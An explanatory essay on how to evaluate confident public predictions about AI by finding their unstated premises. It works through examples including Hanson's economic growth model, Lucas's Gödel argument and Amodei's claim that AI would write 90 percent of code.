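# How to judge confident public predictions about AI that leave their assumptions unstated

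## What makes a prediction about AI well or badly argued?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his conversational test about 30% of the time. Since then computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have called human-level AI everything from impossible to a few years away. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count as a prediction any falsifiable statement about future AI, meaning one that some possible observation could show to be false. This includes conditional statements and claims that something will never happen. Many predictions reach the public as just a date or percentage, with one reason or none. To judge a prediction before its date arrives, a reader has to judge the argument behind it.

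Readers can easily confuse three questions about a prediction: whether it is true, whether it follows from the forecaster's reasons, and whether evidence supports those reasons. Only events can settle the first, but anyone can assess the other two now. A prediction that does well on one of those two may still do badly on the other.

### A small argument taken apart

Suppose a columnist writes, "AI doubled its score this year, so it will replace accountants by 2028." The claim before "so" is a premise, a reason for the conclusion that follows. The argument also needs premises that the columnist left unstated: that the test measures something accountants do, that the improvement will continue, that firms will buy the software and let people go, and that all this will happen within about two years. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme.

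Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, discusses a stock textbook example, "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal". Readers supply "all men are mortal" without noticing. On the textbook view, that unstated premise completes the argument's logic. Grennan argues instead that anyone who says "A, so B" has already implied "if A is true, then B is true", and that the unstated premise is a reason to believe that "if". His version suits predictions well. A columnist who writes that AI doubled its score this year, so it will replace accountants by 2028, has committed herself to the claim that if the first part is true, the second is too. A reader can fairly ask her why anyone should believe that.

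An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The columnist's argument is not valid, though anyone can make it valid by adding the premise "any AI that doubles its score in a year replaces all accountants within two years". Adding it makes the argument no more convincing, because the new premise is far-fetched. Validity depends only on an argument's form. *Evaluating Arguments*, a logic textbook from Open Education Alberta, gives this example: either snow is cold or snow is dry; snow is not cold; so snow is dry. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false because the premise that snow is not cold is false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true.

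Most everyday arguments are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, not certain. An argument is inductively strong when its premises, if true, would do this. *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. The columnist could have argued similarly that AI systems now finish nine in ten of the tasks that a sample of accounting firms bill for, that these firms have budgeted for staff cuts, and that firms with such budgets have usually made the cuts. She could then have concluded that most accounting jobs at these firms will probably be gone by 2028. These premises are invented, but if they were true, they would give a reader real grounds for this conclusion, which is narrower than her original one and qualified by "probably".

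Philosophers disagree about where the line between deductive and inductive arguments runs, and the speaker's wording is a poor guide to it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most outfielders bat over .250, so one particular outfielder "must have been" batting over .250 when his team traded him. The "must" adds no support, because the premise is only about most outfielders. Forecasters' "will" and "inevitably" add no support either. A reader can skip the classification and ask how strongly the premises support the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments and Inferences* introduces validity as the strongest degree of such support.

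### Why soundness is the wrong demand

Almost no prediction about AI comes with an argument that anyone can know to be sound. A valid argument from this year's facts to a conclusion about 2028 needs a premise that covers the time in between, such as "the trend will continue", and nobody can check that premise now. Armstrong and colleagues add that predictions of human-level AI concern a machine that nobody has built or planned in detail, so forecasters get few chances to test a hypothesis and correct it. This applies less to forecasts a few months ahead about products already on sale. Rejecting every prediction without a demonstrably sound argument would rule out almost all of them, including the prediction that nothing much will change.

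Readers can reasonably expect a prediction to rest on supported premises and a strong inference, and to be stated with confidence in proportion to both. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe two writers who differ on this. In 1983, the computer scientist and science fiction author Vernor Vinge asserted that we would inevitably reach a technological singularity, a point at which accelerating progress changes human affairs beyond recognition. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about a similarly radical future, but said it depended on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed. Bostrom may be just as wrong as Vinge about the future, but his argument is better because readers can see which claims to challenge and he expresses no more confidence than two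 likely conditions can support.

A little arithmetic shows what proportion means. Say a conclusion follows if three premises hold, each is 80% likely, and they are independent of one another. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Someone with that argument and nothing else has no business writing "will". Nor is the other 49% the chance that the prediction fails, because the predicted thing might come about some other way. In symbols, with A for "all the premises hold" and C for the conclusion:

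P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

If the conclusion still has a 20% chance of being true when a premise fails, its total probability is about 61%. People who argue about predictions tend to forget to include the chance that the conclusion is true even though a premise is false.

### Good arguments that failed, bad ones that came true

In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the proposal without hindsight and found it careful. The organisers included the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, and the designer of an early IBM computer. They broke the problem into parts, knew that exhaustive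 search was inefficient, and pointed to earlier successes. They seem to have assumed, without saying so, that these problems resembled the ones they were used to solving. That was reasonable to believe in 1955, but it was false, and machines that use language well took more than half a century longer. "A significant advance" is arguably vague enough for the workshop to have met it, and the organisers were arguably overconfident even by the standards of the day. Still, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that predictions this plausible have rarely turned out so wrong.

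Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the opposite case. In a 1999 book he based his forecasts partly on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which was supposed to govern both biological evolution and technology. Armstrong and colleagues judge the law "almost certainly in error". If it held, a few more meteor strikes on the early Earth or an industrial revolution among the ancient Greeks would not have changed the timetable, which hardly any biologist or historian would accept. Yet when nine volunteers assessed the book's 172 predictions for 2009, about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", which is impressive for claims that were often quite specific. The law probably contributed little to that result. The book also relied on a narrower premise with much better support, that computing power would keep growing exponentially.

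Refuting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. Suppose a columnist predicts that accountants will lose their jobs by 2028 because an AI's score on a test has doubled. A critic then shows that the score only seemed to double because the test's makers had changed the marking. Anyone who believed the prediction on the columnist's word alone should go back to what they thought before reading her. But accountants may still lose their jobs by 2028, through software she has never heard of. The critic has not shown that accountants are safe, which is also a prediction and needs its own premises.

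An argument can survive repeated criticism without being proven. Several writers have held that advanced AI would behave dangerously unless its makers programmed it exceptionally well. Armstrong and colleagues report that critics kept proposing easy solutions and the thesis's defenders kept finding flaws in them. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a sign that the thesis is hard to dismiss, but they say plainly that it proves nothing.

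### Types of prediction, and ways of reaching them

Armstrong and colleagues sort AI predictions into four types, which it helps to know because each type can go wrong in its own way.

- Timelines and outcomes put a date on a milestone. In 2011 Josh Hall predicted that within a decade AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions.
- Scenarios say what follows if some condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
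- Plans claim that a course of action would succeed, for example that one could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- Issues and metastatements are general claims about the field, impossibility claims among them. The physicist David Deutsch holds that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

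Hanson's scenario can be tested only if somebody builds the machine it describes, whereas a timeline can be proved wrong once its date passes.

They also list six methods by which people arrive at predictions. A causal model starts from what drives a process and works out where the process leads, as a physicist does with momentum and energy. Kurzweil offered his law as a causal model, to explain why progress speeds up. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining what produces it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a famous successful example. With the outside view, a forecaster groups similar past cases and expects the new case to follow the same pattern. For example, a forecaster might argue that AI will grow exponentially because transistor counts, hard drives and network capacity all did. This argument assumes that AI belongs in the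 same group, a premise that usually goes unstated.

A philosophical argument works from concepts or logic. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a consistent formal system can express but cannot prove. The last two methods are expert judgement and non-expert judgement. The Dartmouth proposal rested mainly on expert judgement. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, relied largely on his own judgement when he attacked the field's optimism in 1965, and much of his criticism was right.

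Most real predictions mix these methods, and premises go unstated where the methods are joined. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and who reads the date off Moore's law. The claim that this much power is enough for AI comes from the expert's judgement. Moore's law has no bearing on that claim, but using it makes the date look like the output of a well-tested trend. The columnist's sentence similarly combines a measured score with her own unstated opinion about what accountants are for.

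### Handwaving and shorthand

No writer states every premise, and text that did would be unreadable. Leaving out a premise becomes a fault when the writer is handwaving, which means passing over a step that the conclusion depends on as if it were obvious or already shown. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists "clearly" and "obviously" as warning signs of handwaving, and notes that the point may still be correct despite the bad logic.

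Mathematicians have thought carefully about which omissions are acceptable. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, and reports that authors often leave gaps on purpose and that refereeing limits certain kinds. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* describes three kinds of gap distinguished by the philosopher Don Fallis. An enthymematic gap is a step the author has worked out but omits because colleagues can easily reconstruct it. An untraversed gap is a step the author never checked directly. In an inferential gap, the reasoning the author has in mind does not amount to a proof.

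An enthymematic gap is legitimate shorthand. The other two become handwaving when the author presents the missing step as settled. All three can look identical on the page, so the practical test is to ask for the missing step. Suppose we ask the columnist why a higher score should lead to accountants losing their jobs. She was abbreviating if she describes what the test contains and what firms did after earlier versions of the software, but handwaving if she answers that this is obviously how exponential growth works.

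Vinge's prediction of a singularity was badly argued in 1983 and better argued ten years later. In 1983 he wrote that the technical processes behind it could not yet be predicted and were "not important", although his conclusion needed some such process to exist. In the later version, as Fisher and Severini recount, he named three: steadily accelerating technology, an explosion of machine intelligence, and competition among people to get there first. Only the later version lets readers dispute whether the processes it relies on make the singularity inevitable.

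Skipping steps in an argument works less well for forecasters than for mathematicians, because forecasters share fewer assumptions. Readers can easily fill in a missing step only if they already accept the assumptions behind it. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend largely on assumptions about history and the pace of technological change. For example, one expert may take it for granted that progress will continue as it has, while another may see that as the main point in dispute.

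Public formats make it more likely that a prediction's assumptions go unstated. Interviewers ask for a year, headlines have room only for the conclusion, and people who repeat the claim tend to drop any remaining qualifications. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many prominent researchers. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the public that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini object that he presented this as a single expert verdict when experts were deeply divided over whether human-level AI would do harm and whether it would transform society in the first place. Someone who heard only Guterres could not have known that there was a premise to question, or what reasons the signatories had.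 A premise missing from a speech or a headline may be stated in a longer paper, so it is worth looking there before concluding that the predictor has no argument for it.

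## How do you find the premises a prediction leaves out?

The columnist's argument about accountants was one sentence long, so its unstated premises were easy to list. Most forecasters write more than that, and the reasons they give can draw attention away from the ones they leave out. Armstrong and colleagues found surprisingly little published advice on bringing hidden assumptions to light and call it more an art than a science. Still, a reader can work in a fixed order:

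1. Write down the claim in a form that events could show to be false.
2. List the reasons the forecaster actually gives.
3. Ask what else must be true for the claim to follow from those reasons.
4. Where several additions would do, choose the most plausible one that the forecaster could accept.
5. Deny each premise in turn and see whether the conclusion falls.
6. Look for evidence on the premises whose denial brought the conclusion down.

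The first step, writing a prediction out as a claim about events, can show that it rules out much less than it seems to. Bruce Edmonds, building on results that computer scientists call "No Free Lunch", showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this leaves room for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet. The argument therefore rules out almost nothing as a claim about events, even though it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

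Analysts can also cheat at this step by exaggerating the claim they are examining. The first trick on the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's list of debating tricks is to stretch an opponent's claim as far as possible while narrowing one's own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend first looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of the prediction, and judging whether it is true later.

### What connects the reasons to the claim

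The third step looks for the connection that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he replaced "premise" and "conclusion" with six terms. Writing Commons' *Toulmin Argument* illustrates them with the argument that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Harry's birthplace is the data, his nationality is the claim, and the warrant connecting them is that people born in Bermuda are British. If anyone disputes the warrant, it needs backing, such as the text of a nationality law. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how much support the warrant gives the claim. A rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant does not apply, such as Harry having since become an American.

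The columnist gave data (a doubled score) and a claim (no more accountants by 2028). Her warrant would have to be something like "when software improves this much on such a test, firms soon use it in place of staff". This is a general statement, so anyone can check it against the last few times software made a similar jump. She offered no backing for it and mentioned no rebuttal, though a law requiring a person to sign off accounts would be an obvious one.

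Toulmin meant a warrant to be a rule for getting from data to claim. David Hitchcock's *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) argues that people who adopted the scheme have often distorted this idea. A puzzle by Lewis Carroll, retold in Trudy Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises*, shows why it matters whether something is a rule or a premise. A Tortoise accepts A, B, and that if A and B are true then Z is true. He still refuses to conclude Z until someone writes down, as a further premise, the rule that allows the step. Once they do, the longer argument relies on a longer rule, and he wants that written down too. Nobody can finish an argument on these terms, so people have to use some rules without stating them.

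Govier rules out "if these reasons are true, then the conclusion is true" as a missing premise, because every argument assumes it and it is exactly as hard to assess as the argument itself. This fits Grennan's view that an unstated premise is a reason to believe that if-then statement.

### One gap, many fillers

Adding a premise can make any argument valid, as it did the columnist's, and there are indefinitely many premises to choose from. Govier gives the example of an argument that the ecologist Garrett Hardin published in 1970. Hardin reasoned that few people would be shocked by a rule that women be sterilised after their twentieth child, so the limit could be lowered until it controlled the population. The missing premise could be about operations on women, or it could be the sweeping principle that anything permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a milder one that matters to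 society. The sweeping principle is the easiest to refute and the one Hardin is least likely to have had in mind.

Filling the gap with small, plausible premises can also make the list too long. Govier tries it on two short inferences about the history of common sense and soon adds seven premises, still unsure that they are enough. She calls the result "a critical and pedagogic monster". She therefore distinguishes unstated premises from the much larger set of things any argument takes for granted, such as that its words keep their meaning from one line to the next. An assumption belongs on the list only if it closes a particular gap between the reasons and the conclusion.

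Philosophers call the fourth step the principle of charity, which means reading an argument in its most reasonable form. How charitably to read depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who wants to know whether accountants will lose their jobs should build the strongest argument available, even if the columnist never thought of it. But to judge how well the columnist reasoned, the reader has to stay close to what she wrote and probably believes. Govier warns against mistaking the first kind of reading for the second, because a clear and convincing reconstruction may not accurately represent the original argument.

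Too little charity leads to the straw man fallacy, in which a critic misrepresents a claim and then says he has refuted it. Charity can lead to the same fallacy, and Walton and Reed (2005), in *Argumentation schemes and enthymemes*, say that this has long been a difficulty with weak arguments. An analyst who insists on making a tentative argument airtight must give the speaker a premise much stronger than anything she said, and that premise will probably be false.

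Walton and Reed prefer to start from argumentation schemes, which are patterns of everyday reasoning such as argument from analogy or from expert opinion. An incomplete argument may fit a deductive pattern or a defeasible one, whose conclusion stands only until someone raises a good enough objection. Douglas Walton attached critical questions to each scheme, and these help to find unstated premises. Suppose somebody argues by analogy that AI will take forty years to change factories because electric motors did. Walton's questions for this scheme are whether the first case really went as described, whether the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison, and whether some equally similar case turned out differently. Each question points to something the forecaster has assumed. For example, she has assumed that installing software is about as disruptive as rebuilding a factory around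 new motors.

### Has the analyst made the premise up?

A forecaster may well reply that she never believed the "hidden premise" a critic attributes to her, and some theorists would side with her. Govier reports that Dan Levi argued in 1995 that the problem of missing premises arises only because analysts force arguments into a list of premises followed by a conclusion. Govier once suspected that missing premises exist only in the critic's mind. She now thinks the gaps are real, provided the critic has correctly judged what kind of argument it is and how such arguments should work, but she is still suspicious of anyone who says that an argument *surely* has a particular missing premise.

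Armstrong and colleagues allow an analyst to construct assumptions that a predictor may not have been aware of using, because the aim is to find out where people really disagree. Experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other, and onlookers choose between them by taste or by admiration for one of the experts. Stating a specific premise lets the two sides argue about the same claim.

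This reply works as long as the analyst claims only that the argument needs the premise, not that the forecaster believes it. If the forecaster rejects the premise, she can offer a different connection or admit that she has none, and either answer is informative. The analyst still can't reject the argument after refuting one candidate premise, since another might work. Govier notes that the textbook standard is demanding, because showing that an argument is unsound in this way would require finding a falsehood in every possible set of added premises. It is good practice to write down at least one rival to the chosen premise and test that as well.

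Researchers have begun using language models to suggest missing premises. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, gave DeepSeek v3.2 a stated premise and a claim, and asked it for one to three short steps from the premise to the claim. A second program turned all the sentences into logical formulas. Because people rarely repeat themselves word for word, the system then treated sufficiently similar phrases as the same, so "a tiger is walking" could count as "a tiger is moving". Finally, an automatic reasoner checked whether the claim followed.

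Feng and Hunter also had the language model write unhelpful steps, which led to a neutral or contrary conclusion, to test whether the system could tell them from helpful ones. This tests the third step of the procedure. A system could pass it perfectly and still suggest premises that are false or that the speaker would reject. Logic alone doesn't guarantee a useful suggestion either. Feng and Hunter introduce the older symbolic approach with the argument that you should take an umbrella because the forecast is for rain. They complete it with "if the forecast is for rain, you should take an umbrella", which is the kind of filler Govier bans.

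### Lucas and his Gödel sentence

The procedure can handle a difficult argument such as J. R. Lucas's case against AI, which rests on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. The theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. In any such system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove G, because a proof of G would make G false. G is therefore true, since it states that it has no proof in the system.

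Lucas concluded that a machine could never equal a human mind. It is hard to see what would test this, because he put no limit on what an intelligent machine could do. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker claim that one could test: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". His own argument, with the premise that they find missing, runs like this:

1. A formal system of this kind cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
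2. Human beings can see that their own Gödel sentences are true.
3. (Unstated) A program running on a real machine behaves more like a logically omniscient formal system than like a human being.
4. So no machine can equal a human mind.

A logically omniscient system instantly proves everything its axioms and rules allow. No person or real computer can do this. People also contradict themselves and keep reasoning, whereas in standard logic a single contradiction lets you prove anything.

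The next step is to deny each premise in turn. The first is a theorem, so it stays. Without the second, people are in the same position as the machine and the contrast disappears. Armstrong and colleagues say only that people "allegedly" have this ability, and a reader can fairly ask how anyone could be sure their own reasoning is consistent. Without the third, the machine might be a program that guesses, contradicts itself and corrects its mistakes. Gödel's theorem does not prevent such a program from declaring its Gödel sentence true, with or without a proof, as a person might.

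A defender of Lucas could correctly answer that even a sloppy program follows rules, so a logician could treat everything it will ever assert as the output of some formal system. But Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so the defender would still have to explain why a machine must be consistent if people are not. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether the third premise is true, but they show that accepting Gödel's theorem settles very little, and that much of the dispute is about how real programs behave.

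### What if history had gone differently?

Lucas at least gave reasons that readers could examine. A forecaster who extends a past pattern without explaining it gives them much less to examine. For these non-causal models, Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual resiliency check", which involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in ways that were possible given what else we know, and asking whether the model would still have held.

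Stuart Armstrong had described the check earlier in a blog post, *Non-causal models*. One looks for a way to keep the past trend that went into the model but change the outcome, or to change the trend but keep the outcome. If either is easy, that counts against the model. Armstrong's toy example is a historian who claims that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. An asteroid landing in the English Channel would have prevented that. The historian will reply that he meant "barring asteroids", which is a premise he had left out.

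Armstrong's main target was Robin Hanson's model of economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson found that three eras of steady exponential growth were a good fit for estimates of world output over two million years. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier era.

| Era | What grew | Doubling time | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
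| Brains | Largest brain size | 34 million years | About 16 |
| Hunting | World output | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 so far |

In Hanson's model, the economy is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years. Output was still doubling only about every 15 years in 2000, which he explained by saying that the economy was in the middle of a long, slow transition. If another era follows with a speed-up like the earlier ones, the economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that do the work of human minds.

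Armstrong finds it easy to change the inputs to Hanson's forecast. A different climate could have kept people hunting for far longer, and better crops or more animals suited to domestication could have brought farming forward. The outcome is also easy to change. Hanson's favoured route to AI is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it. Armstrong suggests that if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been so easy to preserve and slice that emulations could have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s. Hanson's forecast would still have been the same, because the growth record up to then would not have changed.

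So the model depends on the premise that climate, crops and the anatomy of the brain made little difference to when these revolutions came. Hanson says something close to this in his paper. On his reading, only a handful of changes in economic history were fundamental, and the rest either were mostly irrelevant or would have happened at about the same time anyway.

Commenters on Armstrong's post debated whether the premise is true. One observed that people invented agriculture independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years without it. That looks less like chance than in Armstrong's stories, and a reply granted that it made Hanson's model more likely. Other commenters thought the end of the last ice age explained the timing, which would mean climate mattered after all. The debate has not refuted Hanson, but it has turned a vague doubt about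 his curve into a specific question for archaeologists.

Moore's law does better on this check. Armstrong imagines that Intel went bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody discovered photolithography, the printing technique used to make chips. It isn't clear that the doubling would have stopped in any of these cases. The law may still have one unstated premise, a market economy, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

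Commenters objected that Armstrong had tested Moore's law too leniently, since an asteroid in 1985 would have stopped it as well. Armstrong replied that he tested each model only against the kind of event its own timeline contains. Another commenter noted that Moore's law had repeated about 25 times and Hanson's pattern only four, which might explain the whole difference. A third complained that if a counterfactual is plausible only because the critic says it is, so is the argument built on it.

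Armstrong admits that the method is informal and subjective. By his own account, nobody really knows what causes Moore's law, so nobody knows what would break it. A trend can pass the check either because it is robust or because people understand it too poorly to imagine it failing. The check is therefore better at finding premises than at showing that a trend is reliable.

### Changing the numbers

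One can also vary a model's numbers or its form and see whether the prediction changes. Hanson's paper, for example, fits both the model in the table and a simpler one that adds four exponential curves together. Both match the historical data closely, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. The first gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era, while the second gives anything from under three weeks to four years. Both models predict faster growth, but the predicted doubling time depends on which one is used.

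An older forecast failed a similar test badly. In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to human population. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date, which they put in the title. When Hanson fitted one to world output instead, it reached infinity in 2004.

Varying a model's numbers tests whether it is robust, meaning that its answer does not depend on fine details. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a robust model is not necessarily accurate. Suppose the columnist built a spreadsheet in which AI scores grow by 80%, 100% or 120% a year, and accountants lose their jobs before 2030 in every case. Her result is robust, but if every version assumes that higher scores mean fewer accountants, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

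Testing a model's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with events. Hanson tried this by refitting both versions of his model to data that ended in 1900. The simple version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the industrial transition about forty years too late. He concluded that the model's dates were less reliable than its growth rates.

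### The whole procedure on one prediction

In 2008 Hanson presented his argument to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Based on one comparison with the past, he wrote, "we would expect the next transition by around 2075". After that transition, the world economy would take between a week and a month to double.

How confident was he? The article opens with Hanson saying that he expects an upheaval more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, however, Hanson called that opening a bit too bold and printed his last draft, which said only that such an upheaval "may" come. An abstract from 2000 had said that the data "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. Charity favours the weaker wording here, and there is written evidence that he meant it. The claim to test is that by about 2075 the economy will quite possibly have begun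 to grow at least 60 times faster. The argument for it has these premises:

1. World output grew at a steady rate in each era, doubling about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry.
2. Each new era sped growth up by between 60 and 250 times, and the next one will do the same.
3. An era ends after roughly as many doublings as an earlier era did.
4. The growth of brains, with 16 doublings, is the right era to compare with ours, which has had 10.
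5. (Unstated) Output will soon be doubling much faster than every 15 years.
6. Something can cause the speed-up, most probably machines that replace human labour.

The fifth premise, an underlying doubling time closer to six years than 15, comes from redoing Hanson's arithmetic. Six more doublings at 15 years each take 90 years, which leads to about 2098, but he published 2075. Cutting a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months, but he published a week to a month. Both of his figures make sense if the doubling time is nearer six years, as in his earlier paper. He may have reached them some other way, but he could accept this premise because he had already argued for it.

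Denying the premises one at a time shows what depends on each. Without the fifth, the date moves back by more than two decades and the new growth is slower, though still extremely fast. Without the fourth, the transition is overdue by comparison with either hunting, which had nine doublings by Hanson's count, or farming, which had seven. Without the third, there is no date. Hanson also has a separate argument for a speed-up, which depends only on the sixth premise. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and if people could copy machine workers cheaply, the supply of labour would no longer depend on raising and educating human beings.

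The evidence for the date is thin. The third premise rests on three earlier eras with seven, nine and sixteen doublings, and Hanson introduces it with "if, for some as yet unknown reason". The fourth compares an economy with the size of animals' brains, though Hanson concedes in his paper that brain growth is not obviously a growth in output. The fifth is hard to reconcile with figures he cites in the same article, which show fairly steady growth from 1950 to 2003 and little sign of recent acceleration. A reader who wants to argue with Hanson would do better to spend little time on the 2075 date and ask whether machines could replace most human labour, and how fast an economy could grow if they did.

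## What exactly is being predicted, and under what conditions?

Suppose a columnist predicts that AI will replace accountants by 2029. If firms have halved their accounting staff by then, she can say she was right. She can also say so if firms employ as many accountants as ever but software makes most of the ledger entries. Because she never defined "replace", hardly any outcome would count against her.

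A forecaster can't escape this way if the prediction has a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for what would count as it coming true or false. Fabricio Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast needs a stated target, a quantity whose growth leads towards it, and a rule for deciding when that quantity has crossed the threshold. He also asks whether the forecaster has named the population that the claim covers. The columnist could have written that by the end of 2028 American firms will employ fewer than half as many accountants as in 2025, according to official employment statistics. That would have been a much riskier prediction than the one she published, because it could turn out to be plainly wrong.

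### Words in place of numbers

A forecaster's wording can also make a prediction hard to prove wrong. "AI could replace accountants by 2028" is true if there is any chance of it happening, so it wouldn't be proved wrong even if every accountant kept their job. Saying that AI is "on track" to replace them describes the present pace and leaves open whether that pace will last.

Readers also disagree about what probability such words express. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65%, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20%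 to 80%.

Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a report defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed volunteers sentences from the panel's reports. Volunteers typically took the phrase to mean a probability well below 90%, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words worked better.

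### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he added, we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what an app was for, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

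This prediction is more specific than most about AI, but its denominator is undefined. The prediction changes depending on whether "the code" means every line that anyone writes, new code at software companies, code that passes review and is merged into a shared codebase, or code at Anthropic.

People who repeated Amodei's prediction decided for themselves which code the percentage covered. The Information reported it as 90% of "all code", though he hadn't said "all", and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how the prediction had turned out. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, but a chatbot's grade is weak evidence.

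In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, includes the exchange. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported "many teams" as "most teams", and its headline didn't mention teams.

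Early in 2026, Amodei clarified the prediction further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it had come true "at least at some places" and called it "a very weak criterion". He was right that it is weak, because some team may already have met the "some places" standard on the day he first made the prediction.

### The prediction under several denominators

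Nobody has counted all the world's code, but researchers and companies have published figures for parts of it. For public code, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that used a specially trained model to look for signs of AI in 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* explains that the company, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, asks developers to estimate how much of their code is AI-authored, counting code that people did not substantially rewrite. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gives a share of new code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but does not say how it was measured.

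There are two sources of figures for Anthropic as a whole. Redwood Research based its estimate on public statements and private conversations with employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the share of merged lines of code that the company can trace to Claude. The narrowest claim covers one person's work. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) opens with a claim by Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, about his own work.

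| Code counted | AI's share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Python functions in the US | About a third | End of 2024 | Utrecht University |
| Code at over 400 companies | 52.7% | April to June 2026 | DX |
| New code at Google | 50%, later 75% | Autumn 2025, April 2026 | Pichai |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
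| Anthropic's code, with scripts and experiments | 90% or more | By June 2026 | Anthropic |
| One engineer's code | 100% | January 2026 | Nolan |

Amodei's six months ended in September 2025. Around then, AI was writing about half of the code at Google and, if Redwood Research is right, about half of the merged code at Anthropic. So the prediction was wrong for nearly every body of code that an ordinary listener would have had in mind. It came true for some teams at Anthropic, and perhaps for the whole company if the count includes scripts that were run once and discarded.

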